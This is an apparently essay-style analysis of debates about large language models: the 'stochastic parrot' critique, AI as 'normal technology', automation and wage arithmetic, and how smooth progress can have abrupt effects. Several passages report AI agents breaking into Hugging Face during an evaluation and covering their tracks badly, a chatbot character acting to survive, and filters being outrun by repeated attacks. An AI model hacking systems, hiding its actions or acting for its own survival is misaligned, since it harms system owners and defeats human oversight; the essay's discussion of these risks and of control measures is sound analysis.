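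In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used interventions to test whether a model plans ahead. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Using a tool that breaks the model's activity into components with recognisable meanings, they found components for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before it began the second line. They had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

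The researchers then changed the model's activity at that point. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they put in "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green" and no longer rhymed. So the planned word influenced how the model wrote the rest of the line.

A language model can plan ahead while still predicting the next token, because next-token prediction is its task and planning is one of its methods. In rhyming verse, for example, the words early in a line depend on the word at the end, so a model that anticipates the ending will predict the earlier words better.

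The evidence is limited because the tool works on a simplified copy of the model, and the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Choosing a rhyme a few words in advance is also much simpler than plotting against someone.

Another result in the same study supports the sceptics more. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. So the model did calculate, but its explanation seems to have come from human texts rather than insight into its own workings.

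### Proofs that nobody had written

A more careful sceptic can accept all of this and still hold that models succeed only on problems close to their training examples. Millière and Buckner take this position seriously and report that small changes in wording can make a model fail a task it had seemed to master. Standard transformers at first failed almost completely on tests with sentence structures missing from the training data, although later work traced many of these failures to quirks in the tests.

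Mathematical results from 2026 have made this position much harder to defend. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November and said he had discovered the proof "working with Claude". The hypothesis dates from 1859 and puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given figure can stray from a standard estimate.

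The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of volunteers had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate checking programs had accepted it. Aaronson had to add a note to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explaining that the title was a joke, because so many readers took it as an insult to the models.

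No training text contained this proof, because nobody had one. Claude did partly recombine known techniques, as a sceptic might object. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a number theorist's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But human mathematicians build on earlier work too, and if recombining known ideas is enough to settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics, it is a powerful ability.

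Marcus (2026) raises a different objection in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*. He calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thinks that current AI could not have found it alone, because Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the work for months. Anthropic's account gives this some support. It reports that Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked to earlier in 2026, though it found another new result along the way. But according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres also notes that Quanta Magazine contrasted the result with the 377 that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Marcus's objection is a good reason not to say that AI has replaced mathematicians,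 but it does little to support the comparison with a keyboard's autocomplete, which could not have helped Alpöge however much he guided it.

Others complain that the proof teaches people nothing. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must give people insight, and this one certainly hasn't yet. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version would run to 60,000 pages, and that the figure of 250,000 in Alpöge's announcement was a joke. A proof that nobody can follow is still evidence of what the system that helped find it can do, even if these critics are right about what mathematics is for.

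### What the sceptics get right

The term "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The paper describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how probably they combine, without any reference to meaning. That description builds on an argument Bender, a linguist, made with Alexander Koller a year earlier. They argued that a model that learns only from text never connects words to the things they stand for, much as nobody could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

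One philosophical answer to this, which Millière and Buckner trace to Saul Kripke, is that people can refer to things they have never encountered and know almost nothing about, because a chain of earlier speakers links their words to those things. If so, a model's words might refer to things through the people who wrote its training text. Whether that is enough depends on which theory of meaning is right, and higher benchmark scores won't settle that.

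Bender maintains her position in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, where she says that these systems do not reason or create and that they put information together based on probability. In March 2026, her co-author Margaret Mitchell wrote in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot 🦜* that the parrot metaphor was meant to expose the error of inferring that language models are intelligent because they produce fluent language, which people associate with intelligence.

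That is a common error, but exposing a bad argument for intelligence doesn't show that intelligence is absent. As *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* replies, the claim that models lack the internal operations needed for reasoning needs its own support. The proofs are also a different kind of evidence, because a program checks the Lean code and fluent prose doesn't affect the result.

Some critics have begun to adjust the parrot metaphor. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio calls it "increasingly contested" and gave the 2021 paper a close and sympathetic reading in *🎯🦜* (2026). In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, he describes AI agents as "stochastic flocks" instead of parrots.

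In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan advised caution in applying words like "knows", "believes" and "thinks" to language models. When we ask a model who first walked on the Moon, he wrote, we are really asking which words are likely to follow that question in the vast body of human text. He allowed that training on prediction might produce surprising internal mechanisms, but he objected that a bare language model has no access to a world it could check its words against. This objection is weaker for an agent that runs a program and reads the error message, and Shanahan distinguished the bare model from larger systems built around it. His advice is still useful, because it is easy to go from "the model solved the problem" to "the model knew what it was doing" without noticing that the second claim needs more evidence.

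Skill does not prove understanding. Millière and Buckner add that failure doesn't disprove it, since a system can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

### Danger without understanding

The sceptics may be right that no language model understands anything, but Bender and her co-authors never took this to mean that the models were harmless. They put "dangers" in their paper's title, and Bender (2025) lists the dangers in lecture slides, including environmental costs, training data full of dominant and harmful viewpoints, and machine-made text that misleads people. The last of these may even be worse if the machine doesn't understand, because people assume fluent text comes from a mind that knows what it is talking about.

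Shanahan and two co-authors made a related point about more dramatic harms in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, and warned that if the character wants to survive and the chatbot can send messages or use tools, the chatbot could do as much harm as a person really fighting for survival.

Premise 3 is true, but phone keyboards are safe because they are not very capable and because a person decides whether to accept each word, not because they predict text. Neither reason applies to an AI agent. The software around the model detects tokens that form a command, runs the command, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did it by producing tokens.

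Training models to solve problems gives a further reason for concern. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at making AI. This is an extrapolation, and it could fail where tests are slow, expensive or easy to cheat. But breaking into a computer network has a clear test, which is whether the attacker gets in.

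A better argument for reassurance is that some of the worst scenarios require an AI system to act competently for a long time in situations unlike its training. If models are unreliable in such situations, those scenarios are less likely, although accidents may be more likely. This argument depends on a claim about what models can do, which the results of 2026 have mostly undermined.

### "Brains are just predictors too"

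The argument also has a mirror image. As Tyson, in *LLM?*, recalls, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the parrot paper by tweeting "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Written out, the reasoning might go like this:

1. Brains learn by predicting what the senses will register next.
2. Language models learn by predicting the next token.
3. Systems that learn by prediction think in the same way.
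4. Therefore language models think as we do.

Neuroscientists disagree about how much of what the brain does is prediction. Even if premise 1 is true, premise 3 makes the same mistake as the claim that systems doing the same thing differ only in degree. A shared description can't show that a model is as simple as a keyboard or as thoughtful as a person.

Astral Codex Ten compares AIs with people more carefully, arguing that people predict sense data at the same level where AIs predict the next token, and that both are something more at higher levels. The first point is a good reply to anyone who thinks that learning by prediction rules out thought, since it would rule out human thought too. The second point needs evidence about what the AI's higher levels contain. The rhyme study provides some, as does the odd method of adding 36 and 59, which suggests that a model can reach the same answer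 as a person by a method few people would recognise as their own.

Another argument defines thinking as prediction. In *When it Comes to AI*, Newport discusses an essay by the journalist James Somers, who starts from the idea that thinking means using a compressed model of the world to predict what will happen. Next-token prediction looks a lot like that, though Somers is careful not to conclude too much from the resemblance. But a weather forecasting program also uses a compressed model of the world to make predictions, and hardly anyone believes that it thinks. The definition either counts too many systems as thinking or needs a further condition, which language models might not meet.

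People and models also learn differently. Models are trained on orders of magnitude more words than any child hears, and they learn mostly from text, while children learn from speech and from handling things. Defenders of the comparison sometimes answer that people can form concepts without every sense. Bender (2026) objects to a 2021 version of this reply that likened language models to Deafblind people. She finds it dehumanising and points out that its author could not show that the models have inner lives or relationships. The moral objection doesn't settle whether the comparison is accurate, but the factual one is fair. Deafblind people have bodies, and we have ample evidence of their inner lives beyond their ability to predict things.

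Someone who trusted the comparison between how humans and models learn might expect a model to have a human will to survive or a human conscience. A shared way of learning is no evidence of either, though the text that models learn from contains many examples of both.

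## The claim that AI is one more round of automation

The argument that "we've always had automation" is based on how societies adjusted to earlier machines, not on how AI systems work. That record is a weak basis for extrapolation, mainly because it includes so few rounds of automation. Suppose there have been five and all went well. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success after n straight successes as (n + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 6/7, leaving about a 14 percent chance that the next round goes badly. This estimate also assumes that AI is like the earlier rounds, which is the point in dispute. The word "adjusted" also covers very different outcomes, since bank tellers kept their jobs for decades after the cash machine was introduced, while cars replaced horses.

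The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a much better argument for a similar conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. They contrast this view with the idea of AI as something like a separate species that will soon be superintelligent. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Calling AI "normal technology" is their description of today's AI, their prediction about the foreseeable future and their recommendation about how to treat it, and someone could accept one of these without the others.

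### From a new model to a changed economy

The argument divides technological change into invention, which produces new methods; innovation, which turns them into products; and diffusion, the spread of those products through the economy. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference split diffusion in two and list what slows each stage.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
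| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | A model that can do a task often can't do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals use AI to build simple apps | People need time to learn, and risky uses need safety checks |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A language model can pass the bar exam, but most legal work is unlike answering exam questions. To benefit from the model, a law firm needs a product that fits its work, staff who know when to distrust it, and perhaps a new way of charging clients. Factories went through something similar with electricity. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a single electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

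Narayanan's slides report that 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The slides put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time people spent using it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on a given day. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, but the distinction is sound.

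The argument can be written out as follows:

1. AI changes the economy only once people have built it into products, learned to use them and reorganised their work.
2. Each of these stages takes time for reasons that a more capable model does not remove.
3. Therefore large economic effects will take decades, even if the models improve quickly.
4. Therefore people will have many opportunities to shape those effects.

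None of these lines is a tolerance premise. The argument doesn't depend on models improving by small steps, so it would still hold after a sudden leap in ability. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point. They said that readers who warmed to their view after the disappointing launch of GPT-5 had probably misunderstood it, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to abandon it either. To refute the argument, a critic has to show that some of the brakes are failing or that some important effects were never subject to them.

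### Whether AGI would be a milestone

*AGI is not a milestone* (2025), by the same two researchers, applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence by contrasting it with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project scientists knew they had succeeded because the bomb exploded, and its use changed world politics almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that no test result will mark AGI's arrival, and that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

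Their main reason for saying this is that "AGI" describes a system, while people care about the system's effect on the world, which also depends on many other things. This can look like the bad argument that AGI is unreal because nobody can name the step at which it arrives, but it is a different argument. They point out that OpenAI's definition, based on economically valuable work, is about the state of the world. However able an AI is, it can't replace a medical researcher if society refuses to let it run large experiments on people.

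At one point they slip towards the weaker argument, saying they do not expect business incentives to flip at a tipping point "that we arbitrarily designate as AGI". An arbitrary label changes nothing, but there might still be a real threshold that the label doesn't mark. They seem to accept this in their later guide, since they plan to turn their testing project into an early warning system for "capability thresholds" in particular domains. They regard such thresholds as necessary for large effects but not always sufficient. So they deny that AGI is a single threshold for everything, which is compatible with a threshold for, say, breaking into computer networks.

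Their second argument separates capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks it is given, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They argue that capability is a property of the system, while power depends on what people let the system do. For example, a model that can prove theorems has no power over a bank account until someone gives it access. Narayanan made the case to a wider audience in *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, an October 2026 episode of The Ezra Klein Show. The episode presents AI as similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies for people to have "a road map to deal with it".

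The distinction between intelligence and power explains why the cleverest people rarely run countries. But *AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that intelligence can be necessary for power without being sufficient. Powerful people can hire physicists for expertise they lack, and an AI system could similarly hire people or other AIs. The essay also notes that people are already giving AI systems access to email accounts and military work.

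Some capabilities also produce power directly, so capability and power are not independent in a system that has them. If a system can find a way through a security barrier, the people who built the barrier no longer decide what it can reach.

### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is difficult to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier claim that AI's benefits and risks are realised "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". OpenAI's agents did their damage during an evaluation, before any customer was involved.

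In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underplayed jaggedness, the unevenness of AI abilities, and so underestimated how quickly models could improve in an area such as hacking.

Their remedy has not changed much. They trust control (security measures that limit what an agent can do, whatever its aims) more than alignment (training that gives it the right aims). They argue that known control methods would have prevented the break-in and that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. But they reject the view, common among security professionals, that 30-year-old precautions are enough, because controlling more capable agents will require new research.

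These concessions affect the main argument more than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. According to Premise 1, AI affects the economy through products and reorganised work, but an attack on a computer network needs neither. The attacker doesn't have to train the victim's staff or wait for a regulator, so most of the brakes in the table slow useful applications but not hostile ones. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call cyberattacks an urgent risk with unusual properties that let agents carry them out alone. Their case for slow economic change can still hold, but it doesn't apply to every kind of harm.

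They also cite the incident as support for what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents were caught misbehaving while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely. This is some evidence that warnings come before disasters, but it is weaker than it looks, because the agents people catch are the ones that are bad at covering their tracks.

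### Gradual, familiar and manageable

Readers often take the phrase "normal technology" to express a longer argument, with two inferences in it:

1. AI's effects will arrive gradually.
2. Therefore AI is continuous with past technology.
3. Therefore the institutions that coped with past technology are enough for AI.

*AI is not normal technology* disputes the first inference. A transformation can be slow and still be unprecedented, because the speed of adoption reflects the institutions adopting a technology much more than the technology itself. Farming took thousands of years to spread, yet it replaced one way of human life with another. The essay argues that electricity is the wrong comparison for AI, because earlier general-purpose technologies gave people better tools to use with their minds, while AI does some of the mind's work itself.

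The second inference, that existing rules will suffice for AI because it belongs to a familiar family of technologies, also fails. Existing labour law was quite inadequate for the factories that steam power brought, so today's rules could be inadequate for AI even if it resembles steam power in every important respect.

Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that they never made the second inference. *AGI is not a milestone* describes today's laws and institutions as products of an age with much less technological potential, and calls the structural change needed to benefit from broad automation "unfathomably greater" than what societies already struggle with. They also don't think that "normal" means dull or predictable, and their guide says that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. A review in Jotwell predicted that the phrase "normal technology" would lead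 to "constructive misinterpretation", and readers have since misinterpreted it.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the core of their view is the causal chain from capability to effect, not a division of technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They call this a very weak claim that may look almost tautological. But a claim that weak can't be very reassuring, because even someone who expects catastrophe can agree that AI has to do something in the world before it causes one. The reassurance comes from the stronger claim that the constraints on AI's effects will still hold for systems much more capable than today's, and that prediction could turn out to be false.

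The prediction is most likely to fail because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones again. Earlier technologies such as the electric motor didn't design their successors. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor note that this possibility is central for the writer Scott Alexander, who published a long reply to them, but hardly matters to them. They think a model can't remove an obstacle outside itself, such as a slow court or a cautious hospital, by improving its own design. They concede, though, that self-improvement might cause some discontinuities, and that success at it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

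Another of their predictions is easier to test. They proposed that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. A tie is consistent with their prediction, but the professionals had been 20 points ahead a year earlier, and there is no good reason to expect the bots to stop improving just as they draw level.

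*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects more simply that the future Narayanan describes would itself be very strange. Narayanan does expect most work to consist of specifying tasks for AI and controlling it, and compares this to the near-total redefinition of work in the Industrial Revolution. This part of the disagreement is largely about the word "normal". If the Industrial Revolution counts as normal, a normal technology can still bring changes that few people would find comforting.

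### AI as a social technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans compare AI with different predecessors, such as libraries, markets and bureaucracies. They argue that large models should likewise be understood as ways of organising what many people know, and that it is a mistake to see them as agents in the making.

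A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a harvest into one number, and loses most of the detail. A bureaucracy similarly reduces a person's life to entries on a form, and a language model condenses an enormous body of writing. Sahay (2026), in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, compares all three to a "lossy JPG", an image file that is small because it throws information away. Farrell and Shalizi add in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that a model connects its user to the people who wrote its training text, while giving the impression that only a machine is there. They regard AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution" and joke that the Singularity, the moment when technology transforms the human condition, began two centuries ago.

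This classification argument has no tolerance premise because it relies on a shared function, not a chain of small steps. It also draws attention to dangers that people can overlook when they talk about rogue machines. Farrell and Abraham Newman have written about how governments use central points in a network to coerce others, as the United States has done with the SWIFT bank messaging system. If a few companies' models become the usual way people get knowledge, whoever controls those companies may gain similar power.

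The comparison with markets and bureaucracies is less convincing as a reason not to worry about AI agents. It may show that a model is a social technology, but concluding that it is only a social technology repeats the "just an X" mistake. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were built on condensed human writing, and they still pursued a goal across several computer systems. The comparison isn't very reassuring anyway, since markets crash without anyone intending it and bureaucracies have administered famines and wars. Farrell and Shalizi complain that stories about all-powerful AI are "not nearly weird enough", so they would probably agree.

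### The last few percent

Both of these views emphasise continuity. Simple arithmetic shows how a steady advance of automation could nevertheless end somewhere new. Suppose that a firm needs 100 hours of human work to produce one report, and that AI takes over a fraction a of that work, at negligible cost in time. People now spend 100 × (1 − a) hours on each report, so output per human hour rises by a factor of

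1/(1 − a).

The factor is 2 at 50 percent automation, 10 at 90 percent, and 100 at 99 percent. At 100 percent the formula is undefined because no human hours are left to divide by, and something else, such as computing power or the demand for reports, sets the limit.

Equal steps in automation therefore have very unequal effects. Going from 0 to 10 percent of tasks automated raises output per hour by about 11 percent, while going from 80 to 90 percent doubles it. Going from 90 to 100 percent covers no more tasks than the other steps, but it removes the human limit altogether, so output then depends on something else. The same formula is a case of Amdahl's law, the rule in computer engineering that the part of a job one can't speed up limits the speed of the whole.

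The example assumes that the process stays fixed, with people neither adding new tasks nor raising their standards. It measures a by the hours that tasks used to take. It also assumes that nobody has to check the machine's work. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that last assumption, because they expect control of AI to make up more and more of people's jobs. If checking a task takes a tenth of the time that doing it used to take, the factor becomes 1/(1 − a + 0.1a).

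| Share of tasks automated | Output per human hour without checking | Output per human hour with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | No human limit | 10 |

With checking, the factor never exceeds 10, and the last step is unremarkable. Whether the end of the series differs in kind depends on whether people keep checking and can still tell good work from bad. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) reduces the whole dispute to the related question of whether AI will come to do everything a person can do, but better. If it will, checking is one more task to automate. Law or custom could still require a human signature, but competitors without that requirement would have a large advantage.

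Real jobs are more complicated than the example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Narayanan notes that radiology is now expected to grow for decades, although nobody has identified an ability in which radiologists outperform AI. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. Alternatively, cheaper scans may lead doctors to order more of them, in which case the firm in our example would produce more reports and keep its staff.

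### Wages as automation spreads

Output per hour does not measure what workers earn. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh examine wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which models an economy as a collection of tasks that differ in complexity. Machines can do the simpler tasks and only people can do the rest, but machines become able to do more complex tasks over time. The tasks complement each other, so plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another.

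In this model, automation raises wages by making the remaining human tasks scarcer relative to everything else, but it also lowers wages by squeezing workers into fewer tasks. Whether wages rise or fall overall depends on how fast capital, meaning the machines and computers that do the automated work, accumulates relative to the pace of automation.

A small calculation in the spirit of their model shows the pattern. Let there be nine units of capital for every worker, where a unit can do as much automated work as one person, and let tasks be fairly hard to substitute for each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, for readers who know the term). As long as people do only the tasks that machines can't, output per worker is

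Y = 1/(a²/9 + (1 − a)²),

and the wage, which is what one more worker would add to output, is (1 − a)² × Y².

| Share of tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 100% | 10 | 1 |

Wages more than quadruple and then fall back to where they started, while output keeps rising to ten times its original level. Once machines can do 90 percent of tasks, too few purely human tasks remain to occupy everyone, so some people do work that machines could do and earn what a machine would. With more capital the fall comes later, and with 99 units per worker it is complete only at 99 percent. At 100 percent the wage is 1 however much capital there is. Owners of capital receive the rest of the output, so the effect on ordinary people would depend heavily on who owns the machines and what governments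 tax.

Someone living in the period covered by the first half of this table would have good reason to say that automation raises wages. That would be true of their own period, but extrapolating it to the next one would fail, even though the technology differs only in how far it has gone.

Korinek and Suh do not claim that a collapse is inevitable. If human work includes enough tasks of unlimited complexity, some will always remain for people, and wages may rise forever. Wages could also rise if AI speeds up innovation enough to make all work more productive, but shortages of things in fixed supply, such as land, would push them down. *AI is not normal technology* cites the economist Alex Imas, who expects spending to shift towards goods that people value because a human provided them. The essay argues that this probably would not save enough jobs, since television largely replaced bards.

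### Evidence from 2026

So far, the labour market looks more like the top of that table than the bottom. In "No Widespread Displacement..." (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In *Generative AI* (2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

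Both results fit slow diffusion, since firms usually find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people and reorganise. They also fit the start of a larger change, in which AI takes over beginners' tasks first and harder ones later. Neither study can distinguish between these explanations. Other causes may also account for part of the gap, because firms cut junior hiring when interest rates rise or after hiring too many people.

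Software is a better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because programmers adopted AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan reported the results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The gain shrank at each stage, much as the account of invention, innovation and diffusion predicts.

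The formula from the report-writing example gives a rough idea of why. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else, a 30 percent rise in releases would imply that coding made up about 36 percent of the work. The remaining 64 percent would be deciding what to build, testing it and getting people to agree. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only about 56 percent. That limit holds only while people do the other work at their old speed. AI systems can already test software, so if growth in releases started to catch up with growth in code, it would be an early sign that one of the limits on releases is weakening.

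## How smooth change can have abrupt effects

Extrapolation arguments about AI often assume that if abilities improve smoothly, their effects will change smoothly too. The automation formula was one counterexample, because its last step had a far larger effect than its first. There are also more common mechanisms that produce abrupt effects, and the simplest requires only a task with many steps.

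### Long tasks

Suppose an AI agent has to complete a task with 100 steps, and a mistake at any step ruins the task. If it gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰⁰.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically 0 |
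| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An agent whose success rate per step rises from 95 to 99 percent becomes about sixty times as likely to finish a 100-step task. Someone who tested the agent every few months would see it fail repeatedly and then start to succeed.

The curve is steep but smooth everywhere, so it has no threshold in the strict sense. Going from 95 to 99.9 percent reliability means making one-fiftieth as many mistakes, so someone who had counted mistakes would be less surprised than someone who had watched reliability rise by about five points.

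Real agents don't fit the formula exactly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave language models the plan and all the facts they needed for a long but simple task, so they only had to carry it out. The models became less accurate as the task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made them more likely to make new ones. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this problem.

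Agents can also notice mistakes and try again. If an agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time catches four out of five of its mistakes and repeats those steps, its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 0.6 percent to about 35 percent, even though it is no better at getting a step right the first time.

So a sceptic who says AI agents are too unreliable to carry out a long attack may be right about today's agents and still forecast poorly. The same arithmetic is a problem for people who rely on safeguards. If a filter stops 99 percent of attacks, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 independent attacks will get through.

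### Chains of events

Feedback has a true threshold. Suppose each event, such as an infection, triggers R more on average. The first event leads to R more, those lead to R², and so on. The expected total is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1.

Suppose each infection causes R new ones on average. If R is 0.9, a chain that starts with one infection produces an average total of 10 before it dies out, and if R is 0.99, it produces 100. At 1.01 the average total has no limit, and the chain can keep growing until it runs out of people to infect. Nuclear chain reactions follow the same rule.

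Growth just above the threshold is slow at first. With R at 1.01, the hundredth round has fewer than three events on average, but the thousandth has about 21,000. If each event triggers a Poisson-distributed number of others, the standard model for independent chance events, about 98 percent of chains with R at 1.01 die out by chance. A few outbreaks that died out are therefore poor evidence that R is below 1. If 100 such chains start separately, the chance that at least one never dies out is about 86 percent.

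The same reasoning applies to AI systems that help to build better AI systems. The process fades if each improvement makes possible less than one further improvement of the same size (R below 1), and accelerates if it makes possible more than one (R above 1). The effect of a small advance therefore depends on how close R already is to 1. Raising R by 0.05 increases the expected total from 1.4 to 1.5 if R starts at 0.3, but from 50 to infinity if R starts at 0.98. Anyone who expects a small advance to set off runaway progress needs a reason, beyond the existence of feedback, to think that R is already close to 1. Observing the chains of improvements could provide one, since their average size grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000 as R rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999.

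### A lake that stays cloudy

Some systems don't return to their old state when the cause of the change goes away. The standard example is a shallow lake near farms. While the water is clear, plants grow on the bottom and hold the mud in place. Fertiliser washes in and feeds algae, which make the water slightly cloudier each year without much visible harm. Eventually too little light reaches the plants, and they die. The loose mud then clouds the water further and releases phosphorus, a nutrient that feeds more algae.

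A simple model shows how this affects attempts to restore a lake. Suppose half of the phosphorus in the lake washes out each year, and the mud releases 4 extra units a year whenever the lake contains more than 10. With an inflow of *a* units a year, the level settles at 2*a* if the mud releases no phosphorus and at 2(*a* + 4) if it does.

| Yearly inflow | Level while inflow is rising | Level while inflow is falling |
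|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 4.9 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 5.1 | 18.2 | 18.2 |

Raising the inflow from 4.9 to 5.1 nearly doubles the level. Going back to 4.9 hardly helps, and the farmers have to cut the inflow below 1 before the mud stops releasing phosphorus and the lake clears. Scientists use the term hysteresis for this dependence on a system's history. The toy lake has a built-in switch, but Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of Eutrophication for Lakes Subject to Potentially Irreversible Change*, get the same behaviour from a release that rises smoothly, if it rises steeply enough.

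In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns in shallow lake chlorophyll-a*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in data from 902 shallow lakes and found no sign that lakes generally have two stable states. Algae mostly rose and fell with the nutrients. Some individual lakes may still behave like the toy lake. But if tipping points are hard to confirm even in the textbook example, we shouldn't assume that AI has them just because they would be alarming.

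Hysteresis in the use of AI is at least plausible. A company that replaces its bookkeepers with AI agents cannot restore the old arrangement just by cancelling the AI service, because it also has to find and train people. That could take a month or ten years, depending on the work. Where it takes years, the claim that "we can always undo the last step" is false, even if the last step was small.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

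The opposite error is to mistake a jump in a test score for a jump in ability. Suppose a model solves arithmetic problems with five-digit answers and scores a point only when all five digits are right. As its accuracy per digit rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, its score rises from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. The same arithmetic applies to long tasks, but here the person who wrote the test chose to require all five digits.

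The point became important in a dispute over "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) used the term for abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and that can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In simple arithmetic, for example, versions of the language model GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities arrived like this, safety tests on one generation of models would reveal little about the next. Wei and colleagues noted that strict scoring might be hiding gradual progress, but doubted that this explained every jump, because they also saw jumps on tasks where the model only had to pick a category.

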